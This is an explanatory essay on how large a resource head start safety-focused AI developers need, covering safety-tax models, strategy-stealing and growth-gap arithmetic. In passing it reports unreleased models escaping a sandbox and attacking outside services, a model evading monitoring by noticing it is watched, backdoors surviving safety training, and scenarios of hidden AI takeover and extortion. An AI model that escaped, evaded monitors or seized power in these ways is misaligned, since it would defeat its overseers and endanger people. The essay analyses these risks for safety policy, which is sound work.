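# How large a head start should safety-oriented AI projects get? Allocating resources between aligned and unaligned AI developers

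## What is a safety head start, and what is being allocated?

A safety head start is an early advantage in time, computing power or money given to AI developers who give up time and resources to make their systems safe. It is meant to keep them from falling behind developers who refuse to do so. People disagree about how large the advantage should be and whether it would make anyone safer.

Suppose two developers have equal compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train, study and run AI models. The first uses 50 percent of its compute to make its models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve paying customers. The second also uses 45 percent for customers, but it moves half of its capability research into safety, leaving 25 percent for capability and 30 percent for safety. How far behind the first developer does it fall?

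The economist Li Gan provides the means for a rough answer. The first developer's split is the reference case of Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, and his formula for the speed of progress is:

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here F is the capability reached so far, K is the compute installed, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive a model of capability F is as a researcher. The exponent ε makes returns diminish. With ε at one half, halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent, not to 50. Gan's reference developer reaches the end of the road in 18 months while its compute doubles every six. Put the second developer through the same formula and it arrives after about 22 months, four months late. (Gan modelled a single lab and not a race, so this is borrowed arithmetic and no forecast.)

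Extra compute could close that gap. With twice the first developer's compute, the second could spend only a quarter of it on capability research and still match the amount its rival spends. Money helps by buying compute or hiring researchers. Time could also close the gap, for example if a rule required the first developer to delay its capability research at the start. Its compute would keep growing during the delay, so by the same formula it would have to wait nearly ten months for the two to finish together.

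### The vocabulary

Alignment is the match between the values an AI system acts on and acceptable human values. An aligned, or "value-aligned", project is an AI effort that intends such a match and accepts real sacrifices to achieve it. "Unaligned project" can mean either a developer who will not make those sacrifices or one whose systems pursue goals that nobody intended. A project can be unaligned in one sense but not the other, since a careful developer can build a misaligned system by mistake and a careless one can build an aligned system by luck.

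The extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one is the safety tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and write it into an equation:

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

A measures how productive safety spending is, α measures how well safety scales with compute, and θ measures the safety tax. When θ is large, every gain in performance makes a given level of safety harder to reach. When θ is zero or negative, the tax is small or absent. Their example is the self-driving car, which people are unlikely to buy unless it is both capable and safe. In the opening case, if the second developer needs the extra 25 points of compute to make its system safe, its safety tax is four months.

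A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, however the leader got ahead. A head start is an advantage that somebody grants to a developer. It can give the developer a lead or only keep it from falling behind.

The "end of the road" in Gan's model is the end of the takeoff period. He takes the period's start and end points from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. The period begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For the sake of example, the AI Futures Project supposed that a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

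Hazard is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given month if none has happened before. If the hazard is constant, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months means a hazard of a little over 7 percent a month, though the AI Futures Project expects the early months to be less dangerous than the late ones. The results of safety research accumulate as safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard of later systems.

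Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capability, or pausing it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower capability gains so that risk prevention has time to keep up. A rule that slowed every developer equally would give no developer a head start over the others. It might still give safety research a head start over capability research, and participants in the debate often conflate these two kinds of head start.

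### Between projects and within them

One kind of allocation is between projects, and determines which developer gets the compute, money or time. It matters only if the danger depends on who builds the AI. Amodei (2026) states this premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* when he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If the probability were fixed, moving resources from a careless developer to a careful one would change who wins but not the risk.

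Jensen and colleagues model the purest form of this allocation, in which a "principal", such as a government or a cloud provider, can charge each developer a different price for compute and so subsidise one of them. They point out that cloud providers already do something similar, citing OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft Azure. Countries can also affect each other's access to compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead and so gain time to manage the risks.

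The other allocation is within a project. Gan divides a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Since every chip does one job at a time, extra safety compute has to come from one of the other two. The second developer in the opening case took it from capability research and lost four months. If it had taken the same 25 percentage points from customers, cutting their share to 20 percent, it would have kept pace with its rival but lost sales. So a developer has some choice about whether the safety tax slows its capability research or reduces its sales.

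Commitments of this kind predate the discussion of pacing. As Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, and Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Each of the two allocations affects the other. Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Compute given to a careful developer enters a pool like this, and the developer decides how to use it. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the principal knows each developer's type exactly, but moral hazard remains because compute bought for safety can improve performance equally well. Conversely, a minimum safety share that binds only American companies changes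 the balance between them and everyone else.

### Who counts as aligned?

Nobody can directly observe whether a developer will keep paying for safety once it becomes expensive, or whether a system's goals are the ones its makers intended. Proposals to favour aligned projects therefore rely on visible signs that are supposed to correlate with alignment.

A company's stated commitments are the most obvious proxy for whether it is safety-oriented, but using them means taking the company's word. Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, invited readers to do that when it quoted Anthropic's argument that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is unwilling to take Anthropic's word. He agrees with Anthropic co-founder Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race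 to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all. His doubt holds up even if Amodei is sincere, since a company can still break a sincere promise under commercial pressure. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei has a partial answer, which is to give outside evaluators employee-like access so they can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. That would replace a promise with observed conduct, at least for the practices the evaluators can see.

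A country's political system is another proxy. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate on pacing AI development, but The Indian Express reports his condition that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. A political system is easy to observe, but it is weak evidence of alignment in either sense. IFP describes how, in July 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI, an American company, broke out of an internal sandbox and attacked outside services. The better argument for this proxy is about who would hold the power that advanced AI confers. Amodei worries about leaving that power to authoritarian governments. His concern may be valid, but it is separate from whether a system does what its makers intended.

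Another quantity that can be allocated is the share of compute that a developer spends on safety. The AI Futures Project proposes legal minimums for this share, which it calls "imperfect proxies" for its actual goal of lower risk. Minimums are attractive because auditors can count chips. Work that Gan surveys suggests that compute is easy to detect and that cloud providers can tell training from inference (running a finished model). Telling safety research from capability research is much harder. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and a company will always know more about its own experiments than a regulator does.

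To discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety work, the group proposes making them publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that sneaks in capability research would then pay for all of it but share the benefit with every competitor. The group acknowledges that companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, making the safety work less relevant to the systems that matter. It would start with a safety compute floor of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Even a perfectly honest count would measure what a developer spends on safety rather than what it learns.

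Jensen and colleagues define a "safety-conscious" developer differently, as one who believes that safety is expensive, that is, that A in their equation is low. They warn that subsidies to safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety under other definitions. Anyone who quotes a result about "favouring the aligned developer" should therefore check which definition it relies on.

### Where the idea came from

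These proposals grew out of the idea of differential technological development. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argues that technologies with large commercial potential are difficult to ban. An imperfectly enforced ban is good enough for some technologies, but a single breach could be fatal for others, such as self-replicating nanobots. People can, however, influence the order in which technologies arrive, so he recommends "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Vaccines should come before engineered pathogens, and defences against nanoweapons before the weapons spread.

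This principle is about technologies, and with one exception it doesn't cover which developer should get ahead. Bostrom regards advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, but counts them as an advantage if they come from "countries we identify as responsible". The political proxy was therefore present from the start, though he does not explain how "we" identify these countries. He also lists superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, rather than singling out AI for slowing down. He thinks it could help with other risks, but grants that it has dangers of its own.

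By 2014 the question of who develops a technology had become more central. *Differential technological development*, a compilation of existing writings on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as saying that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. It also quotes his account of a suspicious argument that an inventor might make. The inventor reasons that a technology will bring them a small benefit and impose a larger harm on everybody, but that someone will build it anyway, so they may as well build it and collect the benefit. Anthropic's case for being at the frontier starts from the same premise that the technology is coming regardless. It depends on the further claim that a careful builder makes the harm smaller, which is the claim outsiders find hardest to check.

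OpenAI made the idea a corporate promise in its 2018 Charter. It worried that the late stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety precautions. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

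The Charter clause is a drastic way to allocate resources between projects, because a rival would stop competing and help the leader instead. It would also take effect later than a head start, which supports a careful project before anyone knows who will win, because it applies only when a project has nearly won. The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or specify who would judge it, and it leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

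It is unclear whether the clause still applies. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later reaffirmed it. In April, Altman (2026) set out a new list in *Our principles* that neither repeats nor withdraws the clause. The list refers more loosely to periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts". Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but this goes further than the documents do, since the clause was still on OpenAI's Charter page in June. Altman also promised openness about when and why the company's principles change, yet neither the Charter nor *Our principles* makes clear whether this one has.

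### Why the question became practical in 2026

For most of this history, the careful project and its reckless rival were hypothetical. That changed as AI systems took over part of the work of AI research. IFP reports that in an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar amount of time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. It is uncertain whether partial automation is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that it is, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The AI Futures Project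 published its proposals in August, and Amodei published his essay in September. The Indian Express reported that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed with Amodei. Amodei hoped that slowing down might give developers "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical capability.

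## Why might a safety-oriented project fall behind?

The careful developer in the opening example had a safety tax made up entirely of extra compute. Real developers also spend time on testing, build less efficient systems and turn away customers. Good figures exist for only some parts of this tax.

### What the safety tax consists of

The compute used for safety research is the easiest source of delay to measure, and it looks small. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). By Gan's formula, a developer that gives up 6 percent of its research compute finishes an 18-month takeoff about eleven days late. Safety work probably takes an even smaller share of total compute, because developers also use compute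 to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

The 6 percent is a company's own estimate, and it depends on where the company draws the blurry line between safety and capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would count doubtful work as capability research. The figure also measures what a developer spends on safety, which may be much less than safety requires. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled its 2023 pledge of 20 percent. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team the pledge was meant for, said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

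Testing takes time. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. There seems to be no public figure for how long safety testing takes for an ordinary release. Companies have reasons to shorten it. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date.

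Safer designs can be less efficient to run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the best recent figure, an estimate that a new system for monitoring models during training and evaluation adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute is monitored, so the increase across OpenAI as a whole could be far below 20 percent. The system's detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

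Training a model to behave safely may also make it worse at other tasks, though researchers disagree about whether it must. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats some loss as inevitable and finds that newer methods only reduce it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the evidence is too mixed to assume a loss is unavoidable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a promising method that improves a model's alignment by adding synthetic text to its training data, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. None of these papers gives a figure for how much performance a current frontier model loses through safety training.

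There seems to be no public figure for how much revenue developers lose by refusing certain uses and customers. Indirect evidence suggests that such refusals are hard to sustain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Lost revenue may explain the reversals, but the companies may also have changed their minds about military work.

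A rival can avoid many of these costs because outsiders bear much of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that generates non-consensual intimate imagery, where the harm to victims never appears in the developer's accounts. A careful developer that falls behind may also become less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies, but if they behave similarly, the safety tax can weaken the commitment to safety that made a developer worth supporting.

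### How the tax changes with capability

The safety tax may change as AI improves. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes it as low for weak systems, highest at middling capability, and lower again once the technology is mature. This is plausible. Weak systems can do little damage, so crude safeguards are enough. In the middle range, systems can cause a catastrophe while methods for controlling them are still new and expensive. Later, developers can reuse methods that others have worked out.

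If Cotton-Barratt is right, a head start need only cover the costly range. Suppose safety makes a careful project a quarter slower. If it pays that price over the whole of an 18-month takeoff, it takes 24 months and finishes six months late. If it pays only over a stretch that its rival crosses in eight months, it loses less than three. (Whether the project can hold its position afterwards is a question about competition once advanced AI exists.)

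There are signs of the rising side of this curve. OpenAI requires its new monitoring when models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. After concluding that its more capable Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The evidence for the falling side consists mostly of predictions. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, which would let safeguards grow along with capability.

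Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, offers a way to measure the trend. For each risk he writes:

burden = a × N^α

The burden is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target, N is the model's size or another proxy for capability, and a sets the starting level. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than N. If α is above 1, safety takes up a growing share of a budget that grows in proportion to N.

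Canale reanalysed experiments on small text classifiers and found that the compute needed to keep attacks below a 10 percent success rate grew with model size to the power of 0.60. A model ten times larger would then need about four times the safety compute, so the share spent on safety would fall by 60 percent. In his own tests on open models of up to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. However, a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, survived safety training at four of five model sizes when the trainers did not know the trigger. Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

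His mathematics also bears on Cotton-Barratt's curve. Suppose safety takes 5 percent of the budget, with 4 percentage points going to a risk with an exponent of 0.5 and 1 point to a risk with an exponent of 1.15. After a hundredfold increase in size, the total falls to 2.4 percent. After a ten-thousandfold increase, it is back at 4 percent and rising, because the faster-growing risk now accounts for most of it. More generally, Canale proves that the combined exponent can only rise with size, as long as methods stay the same and the burdens add up. Small models can therefore lead us to underestimate the share of the budget that safety will need in larger ones.

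It also means that making systems more capable does not, by itself, bring the tax down from its peak. In Canale's framework, that takes better safety methods, and the research that produces them needs funding. If the careful project spent its entire head start on keeping up, its tax would stay high. The tax could also stay high indefinitely if new systems keep producing new kinds of failure, and a temporary head start would then only postpone the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that general guarantees of alignment remain unavailable even when developers can specify what they want.

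### Could alignment help a developer win?

There is a good case that careful developers should not fall behind at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher, made it soon after GPT-4's release. He expected society to react to advanced AI late, chaotically and with great force, as it had to covid. Governments, company boards and the public would not accept a system with a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. Nor could a company deploy a model across the economy without ensuring that it obeyed the law. Current methods rely on people supervising the model, which becomes impossible once its work is too complex for them to follow. Alignment could therefore become the main limit on deployment. Even a developer who cared only about winning should invest in it, because a careless rival that finished first would not be allowed to sell its product.

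Much alignment work also makes products better. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models better at summarising text and more likely to decline harmful requests. Canale collects early results suggesting that models below about 10 billion parameters lost some capability from this training, while larger ones improved.

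Events in 2026 have borne out part of Aschenbrenner's prediction. In November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their most capable internal models could be safely released, according to an Axios report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. A national poll cited in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, though another pollster ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. A reputation for caution has not kept investors away. Anthropic, which came first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But its grade was only a C+ (Axios, 2026, *AI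 companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*), so it did not need a high safety grade to attract investors.

The weak point of Aschenbrenner's case is that the safety features customers pay for may not be the ones that prevent a catastrophe. Customers notice whether a model follows instructions, but they are much less likely to notice whether it would deceive its developers in rare circumstances. In one internal test of OpenAI's Astra, misaligned outcomes fell to 3.4 percent, from 18.8 percent with its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Yet Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor when OpenAI tested its ability to evade oversight, partly because the model began to recognise that it was being watched. OpenAI adds that Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Even so, a buyer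 would notice the drop in misaligned outcomes but probably not that the model had become harder to monitor.

Guest and colleagues describe the dangerous valley problem, in which partial success at making AI safer can make matters worse. A developer will not release a system that is very likely to cause a disaster, because the disaster would hurt the developer too. A very safe system is fine for everyone. The valley is the range in between, where a system is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society.

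Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion would gain $10 billion from releasing an AI system, and that a catastrophe would wipe the company out. The company gains on average if the risk of catastrophe is below 1 percent. Society would gain $100 billion from the release but lose $100 trillion in a catastrophe, so it gains on average only if the risk is below 0.1 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the company doesn't release the system and nobody is harmed. If safety researchers then reduce the risk to 0.5 percent, the company releases the system. Society gains $100 billion but takes on an expected loss of $500 billion, so on average it is worse off than if the research had failed.

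Safety research is still worthwhile despite this, since getting the risk down to 0.05 percent would put everyone on the far side of the valley. But alignment as a commercial advantage protects the public only if someone other than the developer sets the standard for release. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, under which a regulator could block a deployment that the company wants. Aschenbrenner's argument implicitly relies on a similar check, because he expects governments and the public to refuse unsafe systems, though he concedes that their response might be ineffectual.

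Even a strict release rule would not cover models that a company uses only internally, and customers cannot refuse to buy these models because they are not for sale. The models that attacked outside services in July 2026 were unreleased. Parekh reports that employees are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A developer that did this would lose sales but could still use the models to speed up its own research.

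### Delays, fixed shares and slower growth

How far a careful project falls behind depends on whether caution sets it back once or keeps slowing its growth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that ordinary models of research and development treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary delay. Only some of the burdens above fit that description.

Gan's formula can illustrate the difference. In this example, two developers' compute doubles every six months, but only one developer has to do extra safety work. The table shows how many months later that developer reaches the points its rival reached after 18, 36 and 60 months.

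| Cost to the careful developer | 18 months | 36 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week stop in research at the start | 0.5 | 0.2 | under 0.1 |
| A fifth of its capability compute, permanently | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Compute that grows 10 percent more slowly | 0.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The delay from the six-week stop shrinks over time because compute keeps growing during the stop, and later research is so much faster that it soon makes up the lost work. Giving up a fixed fifth of compute never delays the project by more than about two months, the time compute takes to grow enough to replace the missing fifth. Slower compute growth causes a smaller delay at first, but that delay grows without limit.

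Anthropic's one-time, six-week delay to a training run is a setback of the first kind. Safety research and monitoring take fixed shares of a project's resources, as long as rising capability doesn't push the shares up. The 14-day wait is harder to classify because it recurs with every new model. If each model speeds up work on the next and a generation takes four months, the wait could slow growth by up to about a tenth, but the actual effect would be smaller because research continues with the older model. Refusing customers can also slow growth, because their money would have bought compute. Of these measures, this is the only one for which developers have published no figure.

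## Does an early share of resources last?

If a careful project's resources grow more slowly than its rivals', its share shrinks every year. An early share can therefore last only if caution doesn't have to slow growth. Game theory provides the main argument that it doesn't have to.

### The symmetry argument

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* describes a game in which each player chooses an action and the actions affect how a fixed prize is divided among the players. The prize represents control over the future. The division may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric, meaning that two players who swapped actions would also swap winnings.

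Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition and the last player wants something different. Taylor's proof then runs like this:

1. The coalition learns how the lone player chooses an action. The choice may be fixed, or it may be a lottery over several actions.
2. Each of the 99 members chooses in the same way, running any lottery independently of the others.
3. All 100 players now behave alike under rules that treat them alike, so each expects a hundredth of the prize.
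4. The coalition expects 99 hundredths in total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

If the opponents act as a group, the coalition splits into teams the size of that group, and each team copies what the group does. In general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, where k is any whole number above 1. The coalition doesn't need to be better organised than its opponents, because players only have to coordinate within their own team.

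The guaranteed share rises in steps, from a half to two thirds to three quarters and so on, so a coalition with 60 percent of the players can count on only half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that no better guarantee is possible. For example, suppose five players start with $2 each and choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays $1 to everyone in the smaller group. Three of the players form a coalition, which starts with $6 of the $10. If the other two choose different colours, the coalition does best by splitting between the colours too, which leaves it with $5, half the total.

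Minorities have no useful guarantee. Taylor describes a game where players name a number from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number divide the prize. A majority can agree on a random number and always win, while each outsider has a 1 percent chance of guessing it. The outsiders together expect at most 1 percent of the prize, even if they make up 49 percent of the players. If the world worked like this game, a head start that left aligned projects just short of a majority could be worth almost nothing.

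### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals nobody intended, controls 1 percent. Christiano hopes at least 99 percent of the universe's resources would go to things humans like. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gained influence as effectively as the AI, each would end up with as much as the AI, and humans would keep their 99 percent.

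That argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that can serve many different goals later. Humans need it because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can start planning for that immediately.

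The assumption is most plausible for gathering wealth. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and put the profits in its owner's bank account. The two differ only in how they eventually spend the money, since the unaligned AI pursues its own goals and the aligned AI buys whatever its owner has decided on.

The strategy-stealing assumption is only that the aligned side has a strategy available that is as good as its rival's. The aligned side doesn't have to watch its rival to find one. In a fast conflict, waiting to copy the other side could mean losing, but the aligned side can ask an equally capable AI to search for good strategies and then act first. Mathematicians use strategy-stealing arguments in much the same way. They can prove, without finding out what a winning strategy would be, that the second player in certain board games cannot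 have a guaranteed win.

Taylor's proof requires some copying, because the coalition has to know how its opponents choose. Taylor considers this a major problem. The best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you already have, so a plan for buying farmland in Brazil is of little use to someone with a chip factory in Taiwan. The coalition would have to copy the method that turns a situation into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to infer that method from another agent's behaviour. A capable aligned AI that makes its own plans avoids this difficulty, but then the result depends on the AI's ability rather than the theorem.

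Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on, provided that we also study how it could fail. He adds that a large majority can, without copying anything, stop a minority from doing something bad. Taylor's game leaves out this option.

### How a majority could lose its share

Christiano lists eleven possible failures and considers unsolved alignment the most important. If developers can build very capable AI but can't choose its goals, building it is a good strategy only for people who happen to like the goals it ends up with. Everyone else would have to compete without AI or use systems they can't trust. More money and chips would not fix this unless some went to research that solved alignment.

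If alignment is unsolved, the 99-to-1 starting point is also doubtful, because people may put an unaligned system in charge of companies, laboratories or armies in the belief that it is safe. They may also hand over resources later because it seems sensible at the time. Suppose people start with 99 percent of the world's resources and transfer 5 percent of their remaining resources to unaligned AI each year. Their share would fall to half after about 13 years, even if the AI's resources grew no faster than theirs.

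Conflict causes another kind of failure. The prize in Taylor's game is fixed, so nobody can destroy it. In the real world, an AI with 1 percent of the resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it got half. If the AI cares little about the damage, the threat is credible. The majority can't answer with the same threat, because it wants to protect what it would be threatening to destroy. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is, but says he could imagine it being a big deal.

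A majority also can't stop a rival that it hasn't noticed. Taylor remarks that it seems easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse. An unaligned AI could hide until it was ready and then try to eliminate its opponents in a single attack. If attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, such an AI might win with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Extra compute for aligned projects would then help mostly by improving detection and defence, and a larger share would offer little protection in itself.

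Humans are vulnerable to disease and need clean air, food and working ecosystems, so an AI without these weaknesses could gain leverage by threatening to release a plague. The asymmetry can also favor humans, because machines depend on power stations, chip factories and other complicated infrastructure. An aligned AI takes its goals from people, so a rival who can't defeat the AI could manipulate those people instead. They could protect themselves by avoiding almost all contact with others, but few would accept that.

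A coalition with a majority of resources would still probably keep most of its share if it had solved alignment, kept watch for hidden rivals and invested in defence. But these conditions are hard to meet, and a head start does not guarantee them.

### Could worse values grow faster?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that good values might lose even if alignment were solved. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025, he separates the disadvantage of having to make an AI serve chosen values from the disadvantage of the values themselves. The safety tax is the first kind. Even if researchers eliminated it, so that an AI could serve any values equally well, some values might still be a handicap.

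Carlsmith's main example is a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy lets a coloniser reach the next one 1 percent faster. Humans would refuse because they want the galaxy for something, and so would a paperclip maximiser, which wants to turn it into paperclips. The locust-like agent would burn the galaxy and reach the next one first. Its competitors could copy this strategy only by destroying what they were competing for.

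Negotiation doesn't solve the problem either. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so both gain from an agreement they can trust. But an agent that likes burning resources for its own sake would gain nothing from agreeing to stop. This is why Carlsmith treats wasteful races and failures of strategy-stealing as separate problems. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will prevent many wasteful races by making agreements easier.

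Good values can also handicap an agent in more ordinary ways. A rival without them may be willing to lie and steal, or may adopt a profitable strategy without considering how much suffering it causes. It may also save money by not caring whether its successors keep its values. Christiano accepts that strong scruples about how to acquire resources would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous.

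There are several reasons to doubt the most extreme version of the worry. Carlsmith concedes that choosing the one rival that good values would struggle against is a bit of a cheat, because real competition may never produce that rival. Also, if defending a galaxy is much easier than attacking one, slower colonisers can at least keep what they have. A comment on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence is this much easier at perhaps 80 percent, and the expected loss from leaving locust-like agents alone at about 20 percent of the future's value. Based on these figures, which are one person's untested guesses, the problem could be serious without being fatal.

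A more general reply is that, once alignment is solved, an aligned AI can seek power in the same way as an unaligned one, except that it must also let people decide what the resources are ultimately used for and keep those people alive. Deferring to people about the distant future barely hinders the AI while it is still gathering resources. Keeping them alive should take only a small share of resources once AI has made the economy much larger.

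The reply assumes that alignment has already been solved, but solving it takes time. I find no other flaw in it.

Suppose two companies are racing, and the careful one is equally likely to be anywhere from six months ahead to six months behind. Without any delay, it finishes first half the time. If it stops for two months to work on alignment, it finishes first only a third of the time. If that work succeeds in half of all cases, the chance that an aligned system wins is one in six. That is a large setback, but it happens only once. A project will find it harder to stay ahead if each new generation of AI needs fresh safety work or if its owners' values keep slowing it down.

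### What a growth gap does to a head start

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Divide the world's AI-related resources into an aligned part and an unaligned part, and suppose that the unaligned part always grows faster by d a year. The cause could be lost sales, scruples or anything else that slows growth. The aligned side's odds are its share divided by everyone else's share, and after T years they are:

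odds = starting odds × exp(−d × T)

If d is 2 percent, the odds shrink by a factor of about 1.5 over 20 years. To hold half the resources at the end, the aligned side has to start with odds of 1.5 to 1, or about 60 percent of them. If d is 10 percent, the odds shrink by a factor of 7.4, so it has to start with about 88 percent.

We can also express this as time. Suppose the aligned side starts alone and its resources grow at rate g. It needs to multiply them by exp(d × T) before its rivals begin, which takes d × T / g years. The table uses 30 percent a year for g. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth of the world economy above that rate "explosive".

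| Growth gap per year | Length of competition | Starting share needed to end with half | Equivalent head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 20 years | 60 percent | 1.3 years |
| 2 percent | 50 years | 73 percent | 3.3 years |
| 10 percent | 20 years | 88 percent | 6.7 years |
| 10 percent | 50 years | 99.3 percent | 16.7 years |

Slower growth makes the required head starts longer. At 3 percent a year, the 20-year cases would require head starts of about 13 and 67 years. But the gap between the two sides' growth rates may depend on how fast everything is growing. If rivals' growth rate is always a tenth higher than the aligned side's, the head start has to be a tenth as long as the competition, whatever the growth rate.

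A permanent gap would erode even Christiano's 99 percent share. Humans would fall to half after 46 years with d at 10 percent, or after 230 years with d at 2 percent. Doubling the length of the competition squares the odds that the aligned side needs at the start, so no finite head start is enough if the gap never closes.

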